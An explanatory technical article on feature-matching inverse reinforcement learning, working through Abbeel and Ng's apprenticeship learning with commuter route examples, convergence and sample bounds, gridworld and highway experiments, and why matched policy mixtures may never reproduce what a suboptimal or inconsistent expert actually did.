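# Feature-matching inverse reinforcement learning and its failures when demonstrations are suboptimal, variable or inconsistent

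## What are inverse reinforcement learning and feature matching?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. The literature calls the observed agent the expert, even when it performs poorly.

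The usual motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, closeness to the curb and to pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not trust themselves to put numbers on those trade-offs. Engineers in that position tend to adjust the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks right, whereas showing a learner how to drive is easy. A more ambitious motive is to help AI systems learn human values. Evans and a co-author note on the Alignment Forum that Stuart Russell in particular has proposed inverse reinforcement learning for this purpose.

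Feature matching is an early technique in inverse reinforcement learning. The learner describes behaviour by a few countable features, averages them over the expert's demonstrations, and looks for behaviour with the same averages. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 algorithm on this idea. Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, instead looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a margin. Both methods are easiest to justify when the expert is good at the task, but people often perform tasks badly or do them well only some of the time.

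### States, policies and features

According to the survey by Arora and Doshi (2021), most approaches describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities T, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. It also has a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, a distribution D over starting states, and a reward R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the inverse problem, the learner has (S, A, T, γ, D) but not R.

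A road network suits this kind of model. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at an intersection. Once the driver reaches the destination state, they stay there and incur no further costs.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as one drive from start to destination. The learner normally sees only trajectories and has to infer the policy from them. If the policy or the world is random, one policy can produce many trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each action and of each transition that follows.

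Next comes an assumption that feature matching cannot do without. A linear reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state or action. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s and w for the list of weights, and the reward is

R(s) = w·φ(s),

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The analyst chooses the features; the weights are what the expert cares about, and nobody tells the learner what they are. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features for their Pittsburgh drivers, among them the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind, from hard left to hard right.

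The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the expected total of each feature under that policy, discounted where the problem has a discount factor:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

Here t counts the steps and E is the average over all random outcomes. If a feature equals 1 at the first three steps and 0 afterwards, its discounted total with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If every trajectory ends after finitely many steps, γ can be 1, and the total for this feature is then the number of steps at which it equals 1.

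The value of a policy, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect, now follows in one line:

value of π = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step and in every trajectory. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward under every possible w, including the expert's. Feature matching relies on this result, because it means a learner that reproduces μ does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, without having to learn what that reward is. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present this as one way to define "similar behaviour" precisely. But the equality applies only to total reward, so the two policies need not take the same actions.

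In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations. It adds up the features along each recorded trajectory and averages the totals across trajectories.

### Too many rewards fit

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives the standard statement of the inverse problem, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Two of its three algorithms assume that the learner knows the expert's entire policy. One of these represents the reward as a table with one entry per state, and the other as a weighted sum of features. The third algorithm works from a finite set of trajectories, which is the realistic case.

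Their starting point was an exact description of every reward that fits. Relabel the actions so that the expert's policy picks action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ the table under some other action a, R the list of rewards, one per state, and I the identity matrix. As Jordan Alexander sets out the theorem in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

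(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives, for each state, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the average of this reward over the states that action 1 leads to with the average over those that action a leads to. The condition therefore means that departing from the policy for a single step never takes the agent to better states on average.

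If R is zero everywhere, every total is zero, so the condition holds for any policy. It also holds for any policy if R is the same constant in every state, since the agent collects the same reward whatever it does. Rewards that make every policy equally good are called degenerate. They always fit the data, whatever the expert does, so they give no information about the expert.

Ruling out the degenerate rewards still leaves more than one solution. If R satisfies the condition, so does 2R, and so does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy it. The inverse problem is therefore ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique solution. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing this in 1998 and stress that it holds even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind in the same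 environment will not remove the ambiguity.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point to changes in the reward's scale, which never alter what is optimal, and to potential shaping, which adds bonuses along the way that cancel out over a whole trajectory. Other differences alter the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the expert never visited. For example, a thousand summer commutes fit many different trade-offs between lateness and skidding, but those trade-offs lead to different driving on icy roads.

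Ng and Russell responded by adding their own criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. Their method looks for a reward that makes the gap between the expert's action and the next best action as large as possible, with a cap on the size of the reward so that the gap cannot grow without limit. It also subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which keeps the answer simple by pushing most entries to zero. With both criteria, the search becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Ng and Russell called the criteria heuristics. They are reasonable conventions, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for the reward they select over the others that fit.

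The true reward is in the set of rewards that fit only if the expert is optimal. If the expert is suboptimal, some other policy does better under the true reward, so the true reward violates the condition and every reward left in the set is wrong. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell flagged suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption of optimality, describing an expert who is trying to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding".

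### Three ways to be imperfect

"Imperfect" covers at least three different things, and the methods fail differently on each.

Demonstrations are suboptimal when they earn less, under the expert's own reward, than the best available policy would. For example, a commuter who only wants to get home quickly might take the same road every evening even though a parallel road she has never tried is five minutes faster. Her behaviour is consistent but suboptimal, and an observer who knew only her route might wrongly conclude that she takes it for the view.

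Demonstrations are variable when they differ from one trial to the next in the same situation. For example, a man might walk to the station along either of two equally long streets, picking one on a whim. His behaviour is variable but still optimal, because neither choice is worse. A reward that counts only walking time makes both streets equally good, so it is consistent with either choice.

Demonstrations are inconsistent when no single non-degenerate reward in the model makes them all optimal at once. Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat. One wants the flat as hot as possible and turns the dial all the way up, while the other wants it cold and turns it all the way down. The observer sees the dial settings and models reward as a weight times the temperature. A positive weight explains the high settings and a negative weight explains the low ones, but only a weight of zero, which is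 degenerate, makes both optimal.

The labels can overlap. The thermostat record is both variable and inconsistent, but neither flatmate is suboptimal, since each always chooses the setting that suits them best. Inconsistency also depends on the model in a way that variability does not. If the observer had recorded who set the dial and given each flatmate a separate weight, the same behavior would not have been inconsistent.

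Demonstrations can be imperfect because people make slips or because their planning is limited. If a driver misses an exit on Tuesday and takes it on Wednesday, the record is variable and Tuesday's drive is suboptimal. Limited planning causes more consistent errors. Nobody compares every route through a network of 300,000 road segments, so people settle on one of the few they have thought of and may repeat the same mistake for years. Gleave and Toyer remark that humans frequently deviate from optimality in complex tasks.

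Factors that the observer cannot see are harder to handle, because the expert may have made no mistake. For example, a father may cross the river on weekdays to drop his daughter at school. If the learner's states include the roads but not the child, his route looks like a pointless detour that he takes on weekdays but not at weekends, for no visible reason. Ziebart and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they warn that the planning model may capture only part of what is relevant to the behaviour.

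Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert. Data sets often come from several, however. Ziebart and colleagues collected their Pittsburgh data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, divided it into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of those as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then learned one set of weights for all the drivers from the remaining trips. The pooled data could have been inconsistent even if each driver had been perfectly consistent. A single person's demonstrations can also be inconsistent, which Martin lists in his lecture slides among the practical problems of the field.

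### Five routes and two drivers

A small example lets us work with suboptimal and variable behaviour in exact numbers. Five routes lead from a suburb to an office, and they differ only in how many bridges and tolls they have.

| Route | Bridges crossed | Tolls paid |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Route 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Route 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Route 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Route 5 | 1 | 1 |

The driver makes one decision, at the start, and the rest of the drive follows from it. There is no discounting, so each row of the table gives the feature totals of one trajectory. The reward is linear: one weight times the number of bridges plus another weight times the number of tolls. A policy here is nothing more than five probabilities p₁ to p₅ that add up to 1, and its feature expectations are

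μ = p₁(0,0) + p₂(4,0) + p₃(0,4) + p₄(4,4) + p₅(1,1).

Driver A dislikes both bridges and tolls, yet takes Route 5 every morning. If each bridge and each toll has a reward of −1, Route 5 has a total reward of −2 and Route 1 has a total of 0. Route 1 is the best of the five routes whenever both weights are negative, so her behaviour is suboptimal, but it does not vary. Her feature expectations are (1,1) because p₅ = 1.

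Driver B alternates evenly between Route 2 and Route 3, so his behaviour is variable. Half his trips contribute four bridges and no tolls, and half contribute no bridges and four tolls:

½(4,0) + ½(0,4) = (2,2).

He would produce the same average if he tossed a fair coin each morning to choose his route. That is a mixture of policies, in which one policy is drawn at random from a set at the start and followed throughout. Abbeel and Ng note that the feature expectations of a mixture are the average of its members' feature expectations, weighted by each member's probability of being drawn. A learner that works only from feature expectations therefore receives (1,1) for Driver A and (2,2) for Driver B.

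## How does apprenticeship learning match an expert, and what does it guarantee?

A learner whose feature averages equal Driver A's (1,1) gets the same reward as she does, whatever her weights are. Real averages rarely match exactly, so Abbeel and Ng first worked out how much reward a learner could lose if its averages were slightly off.

They scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the sizes of the expert's true weights w\* add up to at most 1, so that no single step earns or loses more than 1. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations and ‖v‖ for the length of a list of numbers v, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. If the feature expectations of a policy π lie within a distance ε of μ_E, then

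|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| = |w\*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1·ε = ε.

The left-hand side is the difference between the learner's reward and the expert's. The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (Cauchy–Schwarz). The second holds because the length of w\* is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. The argument doesn't depend on the particular values in w\*, so the bound holds for every linear reward whose weights meet that limit. The learner's task is now a geometric one, to get a point close to μ_E. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the method this way, with the goal of matching μ_E closely rather than recovering the true weights.

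### The algorithm

The learner needs the demonstrations, a model of the environment that leaves out the reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that can find the best policy for any reward function it is given. The learner then proceeds as follows.

1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations. Pick any policy to start the list and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert most outperforms the policies on the list. The expert's lead over the best of them is t.
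3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use w·φ as the reward and compute the best policy for it.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

In symbols, step 2 computes

t = max over w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of [ min over j of w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)) ],

where j runs over the policies found so far. This is the max-margin version of the algorithm. Step 2 is a piece of inverse reinforcement learning, since it proposes a reward that would explain why the expert behaves differently from everything on the list. It resembles Ng and Russell's search for the reward with the largest gap, but the limit on the length of w turns their linear program into a quadratic one. Abbeel and Ng point out that it is also the problem a support vector machine solves, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group is μ_E alone and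 the other is the learner's attempts. The value t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point that the learner could reach by mixing the policies on its list.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, part of Paul Christiano's writing on AI control, proposes training an actual classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The system alternates between training this classifier and training a policy whose behaviour it classifies as the expert's, until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

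The projection version replaces step 2 with something simpler. It keeps one running point μ̄, which begins at the feature expectations of the first policy, and uses the weights w = μ_E − μ̄, an arrow from where the learner is to where the expert is. Once it has the best policy π for those weights, it moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ(π) and stops at the point on that line closest to μ_E:

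new μ̄ = μ̄ + λ(μ(π) − μ̄), where λ = (μ(π) − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖².

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 whenever μ_E is in the achievable set, the convex set of feature expectations that a policy or mixture can produce. The new point is therefore the feature expectation of a mixture that follows π with probability λ and the earlier mixture with probability 1 − λ. The search ends when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E.

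Driver A's commute is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the learner starts with Route 2, which has four bridges and no tolls. (The features run up to 4 here instead of 1, which changes the constants in the theorems but none of the steps.)

| Round | Running point μ̄ | Distance from (1,1) | Weights on bridges and tolls | Best route | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,0) | 3.16 | (−3, 1) | Route 3 | ½ |
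| 2 | (2,2) | 1.41 | (−1, −1) | Route 1 | ½ |
| 3 | (1,1) | 0 | (0, 0) | stop | |

In round 1 the learner has too many bridges and too few tolls, so the weights penalise bridges and reward tolls. Route 3 scores highest, at 4, and the learner moves halfway towards it, to an even mixture of Routes 2 and 3. That mixture has too much of both features, and the next weights lead to Route 1. The learner ends up taking Route 1 on half of mornings and Routes 2 and 3 on a quarter each. It averages one bridge and one toll, as Driver A does, without ever taking Route 5.

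The weights in the table serve to direct the search and are poor evidence of what Driver A wants. The first pair rewards tolls, which she dislikes. The second happens to agree with her true reward, and the last is degenerate. Abbeel and Ng don't claim to recover the expert's reward, and their guarantee depends only on how closely the learner matches the expert's expected features. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) describes a method that skips the weights and adjusts the policy directly towards those features, with no explicit reward to optimise.

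### How many rounds and how many demonstrations?

The search always makes progress because the learner computes the best policy for the weights w in each round. The expert's policy is among the options, so the new policy scores at least as high under w as the expert's does. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far along as μ_E in the direction from μ̄ to μ_E, so moving μ̄ towards them brings it closer to μ_E.

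How much closer depends on the size of the achievable set. If d is the present distance to μ_E and D is the largest distance between any two achievable points, the next distance is at most

d · D / √(D² + d²).

With k features between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, each discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so D is at most √k/(1 − γ). Applying the shrinkage over and over until d falls to ε gives the first theorem: both versions stop after at most

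n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the limit.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that the projection version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956, and that the standard analysis of that method removes the logarithm from this figure. They also added "away steps", which take probability away from policies that entered the mixture early but did not help. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), although the rate depends on the shape of the achievable set. In their tests on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps approached the expert's averages faster than the original.

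The second theorem allows for errors in the estimate of μ_E. Suppose we want the learner to earn at least what the expert earns, minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. The proof divides the tolerance in two, with ε/2 for errors in the estimate and ε/2 for the search. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its true value, takes care of the estimate, one feature at a time. The requirement rises only a little faster than the number of features, but it starts high. For 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories.

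Both theorems assume that the learner has ideal tools. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, collect the errors that Abbeel and Ng mention in passing: cutting the demonstrations off after finitely many steps, using a planner that finds only a near-optimal policy, and describing the reward with imperfect features. Each error adds to ε. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, analysed a version with an approximate planner as a step towards a quantum version. Their limit on the number of rounds has ε² minus the planner's error in the denominator, so a tolerance of ε = 0.1 needs a planner error below 0.01, where the limit becomes infinite.

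Rewards that are not quite linear cause a milder problem. Suppose that the true reward in each state is w\*·φ(s) plus a leftover that never exceeds e in size. Over a whole discounted trajectory the leftovers add up to at most e/(1 − γ). They might count against the learner and in favour of the expert, so the gap between the two is at most

ε + 2e/(1 − γ).

Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is accurate in that the loss grows in proportion to e. But the factor multiplying e can be large. With γ = 0.99 it is 200, so a leftover of 0.01 per step could lower the learner's total by 2 points out of a possible 100.

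### Experts who are bad, and experts who are out of reach

Abbeel and Ng did not assume an optimal expert, and these proofs do not require one. They require the expert's averages to be achievable, which is true for anyone acting in the same environment, however badly they act.

The guarantee is relative to the expert, so a learner that matches Driver A falls as far short of Route 1 as she does. Syed and Schapire describe the limit as two-sided, since the learner does neither much worse nor much better than the expert, and they designed their game-theoretic version to change that. Arbital similarly objects that the method will copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

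The learner cannot always achieve the expert's averages. Sampling noise can cause this, because the estimate of μ_E may not match any policy. Abbeel and Ng's printed proof covers only estimates inside the achievable set. For other estimates, they refer to a longer version, which proves that the search converges to a small ball around the estimate. Zahavy and colleagues add a step that clips λ to the range from 0 to 1, because otherwise the running point can leave the achievable set and no mixture will correspond to it. With this step, the search converges to the achievable point nearest to the estimate.

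More demonstrations would reduce the noise, but they would not help a learner that lacks one of the expert's abilities. In an example from Arbital, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may then learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human, and a policy trained on that rule may score very few points, even if the learner could have matched the person's score. Mixing policies reduces the damage, because the nearest achievable point can still match the person's score, though not their stars. A single policy trained on the last set of weights is not guaranteed to do so. Arbital proposes that the person identify what distinguishes them from the learner and stop doing it, in this case by not collecting stars.

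### What does the algorithm return?

The algorithm returns a list of policies. When the max-margin version stops, for every w of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list earns no less than the expert minus ε. Which policy does so depends on w. In the commuting example, the list consists of Routes 1, 2 and 3. If the driver dislikes both bridges and tolls, Route 1 does better than she does, whereas if she enjoys bridges and is indifferent to tolls, Route 2 does. The algorithm is not given w, so it cannot select the right policy from the list.

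Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to proceed. In the first, the designer tests the policies and picks one that performs acceptably. A designer with good judgement may find one that beats the expert, because the guarantee puts no upper limit on how well the best policy on the list performs.

The second way needs no human judgement. The learner solves one more quadratic program to find the mixture whose averages lie closest to μ_E, and follows that mixture. The distance is at most ε, so the mixture earns within ε of the expert under every w. It can never do better than the best policy on the list, since an average cannot exceed its largest member. The projection version can skip the extra program if it records the probabilities as it runs, as Zahavy and colleagues state it.

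With k features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, because Carathéodory's theorem shows that any weighted average of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. Two features therefore require at most three policies, the number used in the commuting example, and 64 features require at most 65. The designer also has to examine at most k + 1 policies by hand.

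A random draw at the start of every trip is an awkward way to drive a car. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any mixture into one ordinary policy. Their tool is the occupancy measure x(s,a), which is how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there, in expectation and with discounting. If the mixture follows policy j with probability λ_j, the single policy chooses action a in state s with probability

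Σ_j λ_j x_j(s,a) / Σ_b Σ_j λ_j x_j(s,b),

where b runs over all the actions. In words, it takes each action as often as the mixture takes it there overall. The result has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, and so the same feature expectations and the same value. Individual trajectories can differ, because the single policy may combine parts of several members of the mixture in one trip.

### The gridworld experiments

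Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time it went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature per region to indicate whether the agent was in it. Each region's reward weight had a 90% chance of being zero and was otherwise a random positive number. The discount factor was 0.99. The expert followed the best policy for the resulting reward, which the learner did not see.

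With exact values for μ_E, the two versions of the algorithm approached the expert at similar speeds over 30 rounds, and the projection version did slightly better. A second experiment varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three simpler learners. One copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One of them reproduced the expert's mix of actions there, and the other always took the expert's most common action. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying learner needed. The region rules were too crude ever to come close. The algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when it was told which regions had any value.

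A few trajectories is far below the 100,000 that the theorem gives for a problem with 64 features, so the theorem is very conservative here. However, two choices in the experiment's design make the method look better. The score was the value of the best policy on the list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward, which a real user would not have. The expert was also optimal, so these results give no evidence about imperfect experts.

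### The driving experiments

The second test used a simulated highway on which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, which was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Fifteen features described the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane.

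One of the authors demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each. "Nice" put avoiding collisions first, then preferred lanes further to the right. "Nasty" hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drove off the road on the right and came back to hit them. "Middle lane" stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. For each style, the authors ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and selected one policy by inspection. They report that it reproduced the style in every case. They judged this by eye because they had no true reward function to score the policy against.

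Abbeel and Ng also published the averages. This selection lists the expert's figure first and the learner's second. Each driver's lane and off-road figures add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

| Style | Collisions | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.133 / 0.090 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
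| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.063 / 0.105 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Four of the five styles match well, with no figure off by more than about 0.04. The weights behind the selected policies mostly make sense too. Collisions have a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty style. For the nice style, the right lane also has a larger positive weight than the other two lanes.

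The expert's and learner's averages are much further apart for the nasty style. The expert spent 0.467 of the time in the middle lane and the learner only 0.320, with most of the difference going to the right lane. This gap is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a close match only for a mixture of policies, while the table describes single policies chosen by eye. Each style also had only one demonstration, too few for the bound on m to guarantee any useful accuracy, although two minutes of traffic contain many separate encounters.

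Whether the mismatch matters depends on the reward. The learner hit cars slightly more often than the person did, so it did better than the person if hitting cars was the only aim, but it may have done worse if the person also had some preference for the middle lane.

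## Why can a perfect match give no probability to what the expert did?

In the worked run, the learner matched Driver A's averages exactly and never took Route 5, the only route she takes. The calculation contained no mistake. The result follows from the geometry of the achievable set, in five steps:

1. The achievable set is convex, and every policy that is optimal for a non-degenerate reward lies on its boundary.
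2. An imperfect expert's average can lie in the interior.
3. No single optimal policy then matches that average, so the learner has to mix policies that are optimal for different rewards.
4. As a rule, many mixtures match.
5. The matching condition does not require any of them to contain the behaviour that the expert demonstrated.

### The shape of the achievable set

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The achievable set is convex because a learner can mix any two policies by choosing one at random at the start, and varying the probability of choosing the first from 0 to 1 traces out the line between their averages. If the learner instead chooses again at every step, the resulting averages may not fall on that line.

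The set also has flat sides. Zahavy and colleagues treat a mixture as a distribution over deterministic policies, which fix one action in each state. The number of these policies is finite, though it has almost 10,000 digits for Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid with four actions per cell. Each policy's feature expectations are a point, and mixing the policies produces a polytope, which is a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart. In the commuting example it is a square, with Routes 1 to 4 at the corners (0,0), (4,0), (0,4) and (4,4) and Route 5 inside at (1,1).

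Now take any weights w other than zero, and suppose that a policy's averages μ lie strictly inside the set. The set then contains a small ball around μ, with radius r. Moving from μ a distance r in the direction of w leads to another achievable point, and the reward there is

w·μ + r‖w‖,

which is more than w·μ. Some other policy or mixture therefore beats the interior one, whatever the weights are, and only policies on the boundary can be optimal.

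Driver A's route, Route 5, is also optimal only under the degenerate reward, where bridges and tolls are both worth zero. If each bridge is worth a and each toll b, Route 5 earns a + b. To be optimal, it must earn at least as much as Route 1, which earns 0, and Route 4, which earns 4(a + b), so a + b must be 0. It must also earn at least as much as Routes 2 and 3, which earn 4a and 4b, so neither a nor b can be positive. Since they add up to zero, both must be zero.

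The argument needs a small correction when features are redundant. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the shares of time in the three lanes and the two off-road strips always add up to 1, so the achievable set is flat in one direction and contains no ball. A reward that puts the same non-zero weight on all five positions is therefore still degenerate. Dropping one of the five features restores the argument.

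### Where an imperfect expert's average falls

Driver A's average is in the interior of the square because her route is there. Driver B's average is also in the interior, but only because he alternates between Routes 2 and 3, which are both corners and average to the centre, (2,2). Each of his routes is the best one for somebody. For example, a person who likes bridges and dislikes tolls would take Route 2.

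In a world without chance events, an average lies in the interior exactly when the demonstrations are inconsistent. If a single non-degenerate reward made them all optimal, every trip would earn the maximum, so the average would too, and it would lie on the boundary. Conversely, for any boundary point, some non-degenerate reward is at least as high there as at every other achievable point. If the expert's average is at that point, every trip must earn the maximum, because no trip could earn more to make up for one that earned less, so the demonstrations are consistent. Even Driver A's record is therefore inconsistent, although she does the same thing every day.

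A suboptimal expert's averages can also lie on the boundary. Imagine a commuter who dislikes both bridges and tolls but always takes Route 2. Her averages are (4,0), a corner of the square, and the only mixture with those averages is Route 2 with probability 1, so a learner that matches them copies her perfectly. Ziebart and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that, for suboptimal behaviour, "mixtures of policies are required to match feature counts", though Driver A does need a mixture.

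The geometry therefore gives a partial test of whether the expert is optimal. Sampling error aside, an average in the interior proves that the expert is not optimal for any non-degenerate linear reward, but an average on the boundary proves nothing about the expert's competence. The test is still useful because, as *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) notes, it is difficult to determine from demonstrations whether an expert is optimal.

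Exact matching also preserves some behaviour when the expert's average lies on the boundary. If a feature cannot be negative and the expert's average for it is zero, it must be zero in every trajectory of a learner that matches that average, because no negative value can offset a positive one. The "nice" driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator never hit a car, so a learner that matched her feature averages exactly would never hit one either. Many different patterns of driving could reproduce the "nasty" driver's mix of middle and right lanes, so matching that mix does not guarantee the same behaviour.

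Evidence on real drivers suggests that interior averages are common. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite a study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest, according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 college students who drove regularly in their city which routes they would take between familiar places in six situations, including the evening rush hour and just after snow. For the journey the students knew best, at most eight chose any one of the seven routes in a given situation, and only six students kept the same route in all six situations.

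Most of these people probably had good reasons. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the differences to personal taste and to circumstances such as the time of day. But a learner that pools the students and has no feature for snow receives one average over all their routes. That average lies on the boundary only if a single set of weights makes all of them optimal.

### Many mixtures fit

When the average is in the interior, the learner has to match it by mixing policies that are optimal for different rewards. Policies that are optimal for the same reward all earn the maximum under that reward, so any mixture of them does too and stays on the boundary.

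For Driver A, the probabilities of Routes 1 to 4 must satisfy three equations. They add up to 1, the expected number of bridges is 4p₂ + 4p₄ = 1, and the expected number of tolls is 4p₃ + 4p₄ = 1. Writing s for the probability of Route 4, the solutions are

p₁ = ½ + s, p₂ = ¼ − s, p₃ = ¼ − s, p₄ = s, for any s from 0 to ¼.

Each of these mixtures averages one bridge and one toll and gives Route 5 a probability of zero. At s = ¼, the learner avoids all bridges and tolls on three mornings out of four, as Driver A would if she followed her own preferences. On the fourth, it crosses four bridges and pays four tolls, which is the best plan only for someone who enjoys both.

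Allowing Route 5 back in, with probability q, gives the complete list of matches:

p₁ = (1 − q)/2 + s, p₂ = p₃ = (1 − q)/4 − s, p₄ = s, p₅ = q, with s from 0 to (1 − q)/4.

If we plot q on one axis and s on the other, the matches fill a triangle. Driver A's real behaviour, q = 1, is one corner, and the mixtures that never take Route 5 form the opposite side. Every point in the triangle satisfies the matching condition equally well, so the condition gives no basis for choosing her corner.

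Driver B's case is similar. Mixtures of Routes 1 to 4 match his (2,2) when Routes 1 and 4 each have probability s and Routes 2 and 3 each have probability ½ − s, for any s from 0 to ½. At s = 0 the learner takes Routes 2 and 3 with equal probability, as he does. At s = ½ it takes only Routes 1 and 4, which he never drives.

The ambiguity extends beyond these five routes. With k features, the probabilities in a mixture must satisfy k + 1 equations, one for each feature and one that makes them add up to 1. If the mixture contains more than k + 1 behaviours, probability can always be shifted among them without changing any of these k + 1 totals. A small shift gives a second match. A larger shift in the same direction eventually reduces some behaviour's probability to zero, which removes it from the mixture. This is how Carathéodory's theorem, mentioned earlier, is proved. So an expert who uses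 more than k + 1 different routes for the same trip always has an exact match that leaves out at least one of them. With the 22 features of the Pittsburgh study, 23 routes between two given points are enough to match any driver.

A match can be unique when there are very few behaviours. If Routes 4 and 5 did not exist, the only mixture with averages (1,1) would be half Route 1 and a quarter each of Routes 2 and 3. But road networks have far more routes than features.

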